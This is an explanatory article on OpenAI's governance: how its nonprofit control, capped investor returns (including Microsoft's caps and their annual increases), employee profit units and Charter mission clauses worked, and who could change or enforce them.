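# Nonprofit control and capped returns at OpenAI: whether governance commitments in AI companies last

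## What is a capped-profit company, and why did OpenAI become one?

A capped-profit company is a for-profit company that pays its investors only up to an agreed limit, with any profit above that going to a nonprofit. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, introduced the term in March 2019, when it set up such a business under the control of the charity its founders had started in 2015. The limits lasted until October 2025. The charity still controls the business, at least formally. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the business's value at $852 billion in June 2026, when it took a first step toward a stock market listing.

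The limit on returns and the charity's control were both governance assurances, which are commitments about who controls a company, or for what purpose, that the company invites others to rely on. How well an assurance holds depends partly on the kind of legal entity that makes it and the document that records it.

### The legal forms

A charity in the United States is a corporation without owners. It can earn money and even own a business, but it has no shareholders to pay profits to. A board of directors governs it and must ensure that its assets and work serve the public, as the economist Luigi Zingales explains in *Profit or Purpose* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview with the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui. OpenAI, Inc. is such a charity, a Delaware corporation that has no stock and is exempt from federal income tax. It has been called the OpenAI Foundation since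 October 2025, though most people who write about OpenAI call it "the nonprofit".

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that what a charity already owns remains charitable property even if its directors dissolve it or rewrite its purposes. Delaware courts have gone further, treating a charity's general assets as dedicated to that charity's own purposes rather than to charity in general. If a charity dissolves, whatever remains after debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use. A charity may sell its assets and pass on the proceeds, but only if it sells them at fair market value.

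The directors owe the charity a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. They must serve the charity's purpose, much as directors of an ordinary company serve its shareholders' interests. Shareholders can sue a board they think is neglecting them, but the public that a charity serves generally cannot, so the law leaves most enforcement to state attorneys general. OpenAI answers to Delaware's attorney general because it formed its entities there, and to California's because almost all the charitable assets are there. California also requires charities to register within thirty days of receiving assets, and OpenAI (2017) filed the form.

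Supervision is weaker in practice. Aprill and colleagues call Delaware "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and point to regulators' depleted budgets. When Zingales pressed Chan Loui on the worst that could happen to a director who ignored the nonprofit's purpose, she mentioned removal and possible penalties, and agreed that insurance would probably cover the director.

A charity may own a subsidiary, which is a company it controls, usually by holding most of the shares, though a contract can also give it control. OpenAI's for-profit began in 2019 as a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in capital and share the profits. OpenAI LP's general partner was a small company that the nonprofit wholly owned, and its limited partners were investors and employees. From the nonprofit's tax filings, Aprill and colleagues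 infer that the nonprofit's ownership interest was 50 percent or less. This did not weaken its control, because a general partner's authority does not depend on the size of its stake. The operating business was later held in a limited liability company (LLC), whose members can decide by contract who manages it. Microsoft held 49 percent of the LLC, and the nonprofit's small company managed it.

Keeping control could also help protect the nonprofit's tax exemption. In a 2003 case about a hospital charity, a federal appeals court wrote that it would presume a partnership's work mainly furthers a charity's purpose if the charity keeps control. Aprill and colleagues think OpenAI built its structure with great care to protect the exemption, so putting the nonprofit in control was partly a tax precaution.

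A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation, not a charity, and its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. In *Our structure*, its page on the arrangement since October 2025, OpenAI stresses that a PBC has to advance its mission and consider everyone with a stake in the company. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, argued that a PBC's directors owe the public no duty that anyone can enforce on the public's behalf, and that only shareholders can sue over the balance. Asked what the stated benefit amounts to, Chan Loui answered, "It's good PR." OpenAI and its critics can both be right, because the duty to balance exists but the people with the power to enforce it are mostly those with money at stake.

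OpenAI has put its promises in three kinds of document. The first is a certificate of incorporation, a legal document filed with the state that creates a corporation and sets its purpose. A charity that wants to change its purpose has to follow procedures that typically include notifying regulators. The second is the OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. The third is an operating agreement, a contract between the for-profit, its investors and its employees, which OpenAI used to limit returns and give the mission priority. A contract gives rights mainly to the people who sign it, and they can usually agree to change it.

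### Why the founders chose a charity

OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good, and that a nonprofit could "build value for everyone rather than shareholders." OpenAI (2025) gave much the same account ten years later in a letter to California's attorney general, saying that the founders wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity and believed a public charity would serve that aim best. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform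 humans at most economically valuable work."

The founders were also thinking about Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory trying to build AGI. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a 2015 email in which Altman reasoned that if AI was coming anyway, somebody other than Google should get there first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it received startup-like pay. This was close to the capped-profit arrangement that OpenAI adopted in 2019. Musk gave a similar motive under oath. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told jurors he worried about safety and about companies like Google having sole control of AI.

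Being a charity also helped OpenAI hire. Chan Loui repeats a story that Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at well below what Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted. If the story is right, OpenAI's own staff were among the first to rely on its governance assurances, accepting lower salaries partly because of them.

Three weeks before the announcement, Musk wrote to Altman that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", or an ordinary corporation with a charity beside it, would probably be better. OpenAI chose a nonprofit structure instead. Its application for tax exemption indicated that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and no role in developing commercial products, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

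### Computing power and the talks of 2017

The founding donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. But OpenAI (2024) reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk testified in 2026 that he gave $38 million. Meanwhile, OpenAI's expected costs had risen from millions to billions of dollars.

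The reasons for the rise are in emails that OpenAI (2024) published that December under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and found that it needed far more computing power than it had imagined. Sutskever told the others in June that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In July he wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because with longer runs people learn and correct too slowly. If training time is limited, what a laboratory can discover depends on the size of its computer. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used for training, and he estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000.

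For the following year, he requested only 5,000 GPUs, for at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs, which donors could have paid. The case for bringing in investors depended on later years, when he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI.

That summer the founders began to discuss a for-profit. Brockman reported on July 13 that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman sketched a plan for a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and at some point a government project. In August, OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

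Six weeks of bargaining followed. Musk wanted most of the equity and to be chief executive. He also wanted to appoint four directors to the other founders' three, which would give him control at first, though he expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the business. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that the founders could create a different structure without that danger. Musk replied within ten minutes that they could either leave and start something themselves or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would not fund it further until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

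OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, who accused it of betraying its charitable mission. Musk told the jury that the others had gone back on an agreement and wanted as much ownership for themselves as possible. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a damaging line from the dispute: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had picked snippets from Brockman's private journal and dropped the context. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. Still, both sides agree that the founders were negotiating a for-profit in 2017 and fell out over who would own and control it.

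In January 2018, Brockman wrote that donors were interested and that investors had a "very large appetite," but in the same email he urged his colleagues to try their best to remain a nonprofit. Musk left the board in February, after unsuccessfully proposing that OpenAI join Tesla. The others considered an ICO, a public sale of digital tokens, but dropped the idea. By the end of the year, Musk was telling them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year.

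### Two assurances in one design

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, saying that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff and that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" (OpenAI, 2019). Public benefit corporations (PBCs) already existed, and the founders had nearly used one in 2017, so OpenAI had in effect judged that a PBC was not enough. Altman later said that OpenAI had needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much."

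One assurance was a cap on each investor's return. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so somebody who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this excess would be far larger than what it owed to investors and staff. Altman explained the reason for the caps in 2020, saying that a company that built AGI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

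The other assurance was that the nonprofit's board controlled the business's decisions. Every investor and employee also signed papers accepting that the mission came ahead of their returns. OpenAI said it was committed "legally and personally" to the mission, but it left itself room to change the structure, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

The caps on returns were terms agreed with investors, while the nonprofit's control came from owning the general partner, so OpenAI could remove one and keep the other. If the nonprofit keeps control but lifts the caps, it can still stop a dangerous product, but shareholders collect the wealth that would have gone to it. If the caps stay but the nonprofit loses control, it may one day receive a fortune, but only after people who answer to investors have decided what to build and when to release it, and those decisions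 have had their effect. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* (December 2024), OpenAI proposed giving control of the business to a public benefit corporation and leaving the nonprofit with shares and charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The October 2025 transaction instead removed the caps and kept the nonprofit in control, in a changed form.

Each assurance made the other easier to keep. A board in charge of the business could protect the caps, and the caps reduced what investors stood to gain by pushing the board aside. Zingales argues that with a cap as high as 100 times their investment, nonprofit control costs investors money only when they want to do something very profitable and bad for humanity, which is when the nonprofit should have control. His co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, objects that OpenAI had lost its early lead, and that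 a company that falls behind loses both its value and its influence over how AI develops. Their disagreement is about whether OpenAI could raise enough money under nonprofit control to stay near the front. Chan Loui replied that it had been raising "tons of money" with the cap in place. She also observed that the nonprofit held only about $30 million in April 2025, when the business was supposedly worth $300 billion. Six years into the arrangement, the nonprofit was still far from receiving the promised profits above the caps, though its board could already use its control over the business.

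### Stages of the structure

- **2015:** The founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit that relies on donations.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control.
- **2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman in November, then reinstates him, and most of the directors who voted him out leave.
- **2024:** OpenAI proposes in December that a PBC run the business without nonprofit control.
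- **2025:** OpenAI (2025) decides in May to keep nonprofit control; in October ordinary shares in a PBC replace the capped interests.
- **2026:** Musk loses his lawsuit in May, and in June OpenAI announces a confidential filing for a stock market listing.

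## How did the return caps work, and who could change them?

OpenAI LP set its return caps by contract, agreeing with each investor in advance on the most that investor could ever take out. OpenAI published a figure only for the first round, 100 times the investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us." It expected later caps to be lower because people who invested after the research had advanced would be taking less risk. The amount that investors could collect ahead of the nonprofit therefore depended on private agreements that OpenAI was still making.

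### The order of payment

A cap limited the money an investor received from the business, but not the business's profits or its value on paper. When OpenAI LP had money to spare, the people in charge could reinvest it or pay it out. Payouts went to investors and employees until they reached their caps, and any profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one investor puts in $10 million at a cap of 100x and another puts in $100 million at 10x. Each can receive up to $1 billion, so the business must pay out $2 billion before the nonprofit gets anything.

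| Total paid out | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 60% |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion | 90% |

When the two investors have received $1.5 billion, they have made almost 14 times their money together, and the nonprofit has received nothing. The nonprofit does well only if the business succeeds on a scale that few companies reach. A lower multiple does not necessarily mean the nonprofit is paid sooner. The second investor's multiple is a tenth of the first's, but the second invested ten times as much, so each can receive $1 billion before the nonprofit is paid.

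A very high cap also does little to change how investors behave. If they think the best realistic outcome is 50 times their money, a 100x cap costs them nothing, and they have the same reasons to press for profit as any other shareholder. TechCrunch raised this objection on the day of the announcement. It reported worries that the structure was limited "in name only" and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. Musk made a similar argument at the 2026 trial, when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on his earlier testimony that capped profits would not break the agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), he replied that "it depends on how high the cap is," and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit.

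OpenAI defended the 100x cap by predicting that AGI would earn so much that most of the money would still go to the nonprofit. If OpenAI became only a very successful technology company, investors' returns might never reach the cap.

### What Microsoft agreed to

Microsoft first invested four months after the announcement. The court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Musk's lawsuit gives the clearest account of Microsoft's caps, which it lists among the facts neither side disputed.

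| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20x |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6x |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6x at first |

OpenAI had said that later multiples would be lower, and Microsoft's 2023 multiple was less than a third of its 2019 one. But Microsoft invested so much more in 2023 that the new cap let it collect three times as much money ahead of the nonprofit as the 2019 cap had.

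Before any annual increase, the three caps total $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo with the same figure in January 2023. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target, and GeekWire describes it as a projection. Since it equals the sum of the caps, it was probably the most Microsoft could receive under the contracts, rather than an estimate of what OpenAI was likely to earn. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in court and said the return could just as easily have been zero.

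Microsoft does not seem to have regarded its first cap as much of a sacrifice. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers cite an internal email from Microsoft's chief financial officer, who described the cap as "larger than 90% of public companies" and as neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." The lawyers chose these lines to help Musk's case, but the arithmetic supports the officer's view, since an investor who makes 20 times the original sum in ten years has earned about 35 percent a year.

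Microsoft's cap also applied only to its return as an investor. Under its 2019 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to the nonprofit and the for-profit, and received an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one of their models. Later agreements widened those rights. Microsoft could therefore profit from selling computing power and AI products without those profits counting toward its $92 billion cap. This may help explain why it accepted a return multiple so far below the first round's.

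The total owed to everyone mattered more to the nonprofit than any one investor's cap. OpenAI's representative testified in a deposition that the total was "north of $250 billion," and that the business had to reach it before sharing the remainder with the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers put the total for outside investors at $261 billion under the 2023 terms. According to their filing, Microsoft would receive 49 percent of profits and the nonprofit 2 percent until investors had collected that sum. If the remaining 49 percent also counted toward the $261 billion, the nonprofit would have received only about $5 billion by the time investors had collected the full amount.

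The 2 percent share is only alleged, but it would slightly change the order of payment in the example above, because the nonprofit would get a small amount before the caps filled. The total is better supported, since OpenAI's own witness gave nearly the same number. It may also have been higher at first. According to the same filing, Altman told Microsoft in November 2018 that the nonprofit would receive the balance if returns ever reached $500 billion. He was more likely talking about all investors together than about Microsoft's first investment, as Heath's column has it, because the contract capped returns on that investment at $20 billion.

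In late 2023, press reports valued the for-profit at $80–90 billion, about a third of the $261 billion it had to pay out before the nonprofit's main claim began, so profits above the caps still looked remote. By April 2025 the reported value was $300 billion. Investors normally pay less than they expect to receive later, so a price that high is hard to explain unless they expected payouts well beyond $261 billion. New investments would have added their own caps, but the old limits were beginning to matter. By then, OpenAI had proposed a structure with ordinary shares, which have no caps.

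### Employees' profit units

OpenAI said in 2019 that it had also capped employees' returns, but it did not give the figure. A cap set as a multiple of the sum invested does not work for people who invest nothing, and some of the largest stakes belonged to such people. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the court he had invested none of his own money in the company. He received a significant stake when OpenAI created the for-profit in 2019, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The $30 billion is the stake's value after the caps were removed, so we can't tell from it what his cap had been.

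More is known about how employees held their interests. Many held profit units, which give the owner a share of profits and losses, through a company, Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out how the units worked. A standard grant vested over four years, meaning the employee gradually earned the right to keep it. A quarter vested on the first anniversary and the rest in monthly installments. Holders needed the company's consent to transfer their units. Those who left had 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims, or the company would cancel the units.

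Even before OpenAI made a profit, employees could sell vested units in a tender offer, an organized sale to outside buyers. The manager of Aestas decided how many units employees could sell, at what price and to whom. Unless the company agreed otherwise, buyers took over the seller's economic rights in proportion to what they bought, so a sale transferred an existing claim on future profits rather than creating a new one.

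This meant that employees could become very rich while the nonprofit was still waiting for its share. In November 2023, when Microsoft was considering hiring most of OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated in a text message that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion if the vested units of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were included. Heath points out that the difference implies a stake of about $4 billion for Sutskever, who was also one of the directors responsible for protecting the nonprofit.

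### The board's power over the caps

OpenAI GP LLC, the small company through which the nonprofit's board controlled the business, also managed Aestas. No investor could get a cap, or a higher cap, unless entities that the board ultimately controlled agreed to it.

This gave the board a power to refuse higher caps that others had little reason to use. Investors were unlikely to object to a higher cap on their own returns. Employees might object to a higher cap for someone else if it diluted their own share, but they also wanted the business to raise money. The nonprofit stood to lose directly, because every dollar added to a cap was a dollar it might otherwise have received. It had also given up a great deal in return for its claim. According to the court's order, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all of its employees into the new for-profit after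 creating it. Control and the right to above-cap profits were most of what the nonprofit had left.

The directors also owed their legal duties to the nonprofit. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, quotes the August 2018 term sheet for OpenAI LP, under which the directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners." If they had agreed to a larger return for investors, they would have had to justify it to the nonprofit, whereas an ordinary company's board might have to explain to its shareholders why it had refused one.

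In 2019 OpenAI also announced two rules to keep directors from voting in their own interest. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. When the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, only directors without such stakes could vote. OpenAI gave decisions about payouts as one example, and a decision to raise an investor's cap seems to be another.

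The board had eight directors in March 2019, so the first rule allowed at most three to hold stakes. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman worked for OpenAI. Altman had told Musk the previous summer that he did not plan to take equity, because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted," and he wrote in 2022 that he had never had any. If so, he could vote on the caps, while Brockman, who held a stake, could not. The case of Reid Hoffman, a director and the co-founder of LinkedIn, was less clear because his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. The announced rule applied to directors' own stakes, and OpenAI did not explain how it treated a stake that belonged to a director's foundation.

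A similar gap appeared later with OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in young companies and gave them help from OpenAI's engineers. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board did not know Altman owned the fund until another director, Adam D'Angelo, heard questions about it at a dinner and asked the company to explain. Toner was concerned that Altman had not disclosed this, because the board counted him as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. The fund was not a stake in the partnership, so he could have complied with the wording of the 2019 rule and still had a financial interest in OpenAI's decisions. The directors also could not apply the rule without knowing about each other's interests.

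The rule did not cover other kinds of dependence. A chief executive without equity still has to raise enough money to keep the company going, and a higher cap makes that easier. Altman negotiated with Microsoft on OpenAI's behalf and, because he had no stake, could also vote as a director. The rule removed the most obvious conflict, which is more than most startups do, but it could not make the remaining directors willing to refuse an investor whose money the company needed.

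Much of the paperwork also went through Altman. The 2023 Aestas agreement has signature blocks for the manager, OpenAI GP LLC, and for the members. OpenAI GP LLC also signed for the members under a power of attorney, and the blocks all name Altman as its chief executive. Private companies with hundreds of holders often use such powers to avoid collecting every signature. The signatures are therefore little evidence that anyone outside management had looked at the terms.

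Aprill and colleagues warn that even the most careful structure would be "for naught" unless the directors carried out their duties. They found in the nonprofit's tax filings that the partnership agreement required any contract with the nonprofit to be at least as favorable to it as a deal between unrelated parties. As described, this safeguard covered the nonprofit's own dealings with the partnership, but the caps were in agreements with investors, where the nonprofit's protection depended mainly on how its directors voted.

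### No public register and no outside consent

The 2019 announcement did not create a public register of the caps, commit OpenAI to disclosing new or changed caps, or require consent from anyone outside the company. OpenAI also did not promise to notify regulators, as charities typically must when they change their purposes, even though a higher cap could cost its charity billions.

Microsoft's investments show how little outsiders could learn. According to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI left the 20x multiple out of its 2019 announcement at Microsoft's request, and neither company announced the $2 billion investment of 2021. Someone reading the original description of OpenAI LP in 2022 would have known about the 100x cap for the first round, but not how much money had to be paid to others before the nonprofit.

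Musk, one of OpenAI's largest donors, did not have the details either. Altman sent him the term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. The court found no evidence that Altman had told him the specifics of the cap. When OpenAI's lawyer asked at trial whether he knew what Microsoft's cap was, Musk did not seem clear about it, according to The Verge's *We're still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet*. The lawyer wanted to show that Musk had been careless. Perhaps Musk had been, but the documents Altman sent would not have told him how much investors could receive before returns went to the nonprofit.

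OpenAI had an ordinary business reason to keep the caps secret. Private companies rarely publish investment terms, and if OpenAI had revealed that one investor got a 20x cap, the next might have refused to accept 6x. Secrecy may therefore have helped OpenAI negotiate lower caps, which would have been good for the nonprofit. But it also prevented donors, prospective employees and the public from checking an assurance that OpenAI had invited them to rely on. OpenAI could have protected its bargaining position and still reported each year the total that the business had to pay out before the nonprofit's main claim began.

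### From 100x to caps that rose every year

In 2019 OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes," but it did not say who would decide on an update or whether it would tell the public. In February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a restructuring that would, among other things, take formal control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI did not carry out that part, but in January 2023 it replaced OpenAI LP with a new company, OpenAI Global, LLC, as the vehicle for outside investment.

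At first, caps on new investments fell, as OpenAI had promised. In 2021 Altman said that the cap was in "single digits now," apparently referring to new investments. Microsoft's contract from March of that year, which set a cap of 6x, supports this. His remark did not mean that OpenAI had lowered the cap for first-round investors, who had separately negotiated 100x.

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The Economist described this as a rule change that applied to the 100x cap. OpenAI had not announced it. The court's order later confirmed such an increase for one investment, Microsoft's $10 billion of January 2023, which came with a $60 billion cap that would grow at that rate. The increase was one of the investment's original terms, so OpenAI did not loosen an existing cap. For the first-round investors, the only evidence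 of an increase is the press reports. If those were right, OpenAI had changed an assurance it had already made publicly.

The increase may have applied to more than the $60 billion cap, judging by a footnote in Smith's memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire reports that the footnote described a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double Microsoft's return within four years. If only the $60 billion cap rose, and the increases compounded, Microsoft's maximum would go from $92 billion to about $156 billion after four increases, well short of double. If all three caps rose, it would reach about $191 billion. The footnote therefore fits a general increase better, but "roughly double" is imprecise and may have referred to the 2023 investment alone.

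The four years also suggest that the increases compounded, with each 20 percent applied to the previous year's higher cap. At 20 percent of the original cap each year, doubling would take five years. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* likewise describes the increase as compounding. Over a long period the difference is very large, as a 100x cap shows:

| Annual increases | If compounded | If not compounded |
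|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120x | 120x |
| 5 | 249x | 200x |
| 10 | 619x | 300x |

In the earlier example, the business had to pay its two investors $2 billion before the nonprofit received anything, so total payouts of $5 billion left the nonprofit with $3 billion. If the business makes no payouts until after the fifth increase in both caps, and the increases compound, the investors can collect almost $4.98 billion and the same $5 billion leaves the nonprofit about $23 million. Without compounding, the nonprofit would get $1 billion.

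One reasonable argument for letting a cap grow is that, under a fixed cap, investors' annual return falls the longer they wait. A return of six times the investment is about 20 percent a year if it arrives after ten years, but only about 9 percent after twenty. A fixed cap therefore gives investors a reason to demand early profits, and OpenAI was supposed to be able to put safety ahead of those. A cap that rises with time weakens that incentive because investors lose less by waiting.

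But 20 percent a year is far more than investors would need as compensation for waiting. If the increases compounded, the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment could never have held its return below 20 percent a year, however long Microsoft waited. The first increase alone added $12 billion to the cap. If Microsoft was receiving 49 percent of profits, as Musk's lawyers say, OpenAI would have had to pay out more than $24 billion in a single year to keep Microsoft's remaining claim from growing. If OpenAI had taken many years to become highly profitable, it might never have paid investors up to their caps, and the nonprofit would have been left with little beyond the small share it received along the way.

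The October 2025 recapitalization removed the caps soon after the increases began. If the first increase took effect in January 2025, Microsoft's cap had risen from $60 billion to $72 billion by then.

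## What did OpenAI's mission clauses promise, and who relied on them?

OpenAI kept the terms of its return caps private but publicized its mission. It wrote the mission into the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the OpenAI Charter and the for-profit's operating agreement. The wording varied, and the three documents had very different legal force.

### The certificate of incorporation

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, three days before it announced itself publicly. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes a copy. Under the certificate, the nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source" it (release it for anyone to use) "when applicable." The nonprofit was not organized for anyone's private gain,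 and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes. The purpose clause did not mention AGI or safety.

The certificate legally bound the nonprofit and its directors, and the attorneys general could enforce it. Whether a donor could also enforce it became an issue in Musk's lawsuit. The directors could change the certificate, however, because under the bylaws of January 2016 the corporation's members voted on amendments, and the directors were the only members. The certificate itself said the corporation would have no members, but the same people were in charge either way. In August 2017 OpenAI's three listed directors were Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, its president. Under the bylaws, they could reword OpenAI's purpose without anyone else's vote, but they could not have released its existing assets from charitable use.

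OpenAI later reworded its 2015 statement of purpose. Not for Private Gain, the open letter of April 2025, quotes a version filed on April 23, 2020, which gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." This is more demanding than the 2015 wording, because OpenAI could fund research, publish it and still fail to make AGI benefit everyone. Outsiders could find the amendment in state filings, but the bylaws did not require OpenAI to announce it. The directors seem to have changed the bylaws as well, because the 2016 version allowed at most seven directors and there were eight by March 2019.

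### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and expected it to remain a guide throughout the development of AGI. Its stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. It promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power," and to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

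The Charter used the legal term "fiduciary duty" for its commitment to humanity but gave no one a way to enforce it. Nobody signed the Charter as a contract, and OpenAI named no outside party to judge whether it was keeping its commitments. The nonprofit's directors owed a fiduciary duty to its charitable purpose under charity law, but that duty would have existed without the Charter. OpenAI also set no procedure for amending the Charter. It could edit the web page at will, and outsiders would learn of a change only if OpenAI told them or if they compared the page with old copies.

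Altman described a looser kind of enforcement, by the public. The open letter quotes his 2018 remark about the Charter's limits on what OpenAI would do for money: "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that."

### The operating agreement and its boxed notice

The Charter gained some legal force in 2019 through the for-profit's contracts. OpenAI announced that all investors and employees signed agreements that the for-profit's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake as a result.

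OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, quotes part of the notice, under which the duty to the mission took precedence "over any obligation to generate a profit." The for-profit might never make a profit, and it could reinvest all its cash flow in research without owing investors anything. Not for Private Gain argued in a follow-up letter that the operating agreement had also changed the legal duties of the people running the business, requiring them to advance the mission above all else.

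The notice protected OpenAI from its investors more than it protected the public. An investor who had signed it could hardly sue over the board's decision to delay a profitable product on safety grounds. But if the board rushed the product out, members of the public could not use the agreement against OpenAI, because they had not signed it.

| Document | Whom it bound in law | Who could change it | How outsiders would learn of a change |
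|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The nonprofit and its directors | The directors | By checking state filings |
| Charter | Nobody directly, though investors and employees accepted its priority by contract | OpenAI | By noticing that the web page had changed |
| Operating agreement | The for-profit, its investors and its employees | The parties | Only if OpenAI, a party or a court disclosed it |

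### The promise to stop competing

The most unusual promise in the Charter was that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that competition in the last stage of development would leave no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

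The promise left OpenAI to interpret almost every term. It did not specify who would judge a rival's values, how to estimate the rival's chances, or what "assisting" involved. If OpenAI regarded no rival as value-aligned, the promise would never apply, and the open letter urged the attorneys general to ask whether that was OpenAI's position. Altman's forecasts do not settle whether the trigger has been met. In January 2025 he predicted that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term ending in January 2029. That forecast covers four years rather than the trigger's two, and he did not predict that a rival would get there first.

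In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI went further and said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received nothing. Its deal with Microsoft that summer may have undercut this promise. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They report that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the merger clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to the report, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this.

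Tech Brew attributes part of the account to notes by Amodei, who now runs a competitor, so his description may be one-sided. A veto over mergers would still have left OpenAI free to pause its own work or lend staff and computing power to another laboratory, but a merger was the form of help OpenAI had advertised in March. If the report is right, an investor could forbid a merger while OpenAI's public promise stayed online unchanged.

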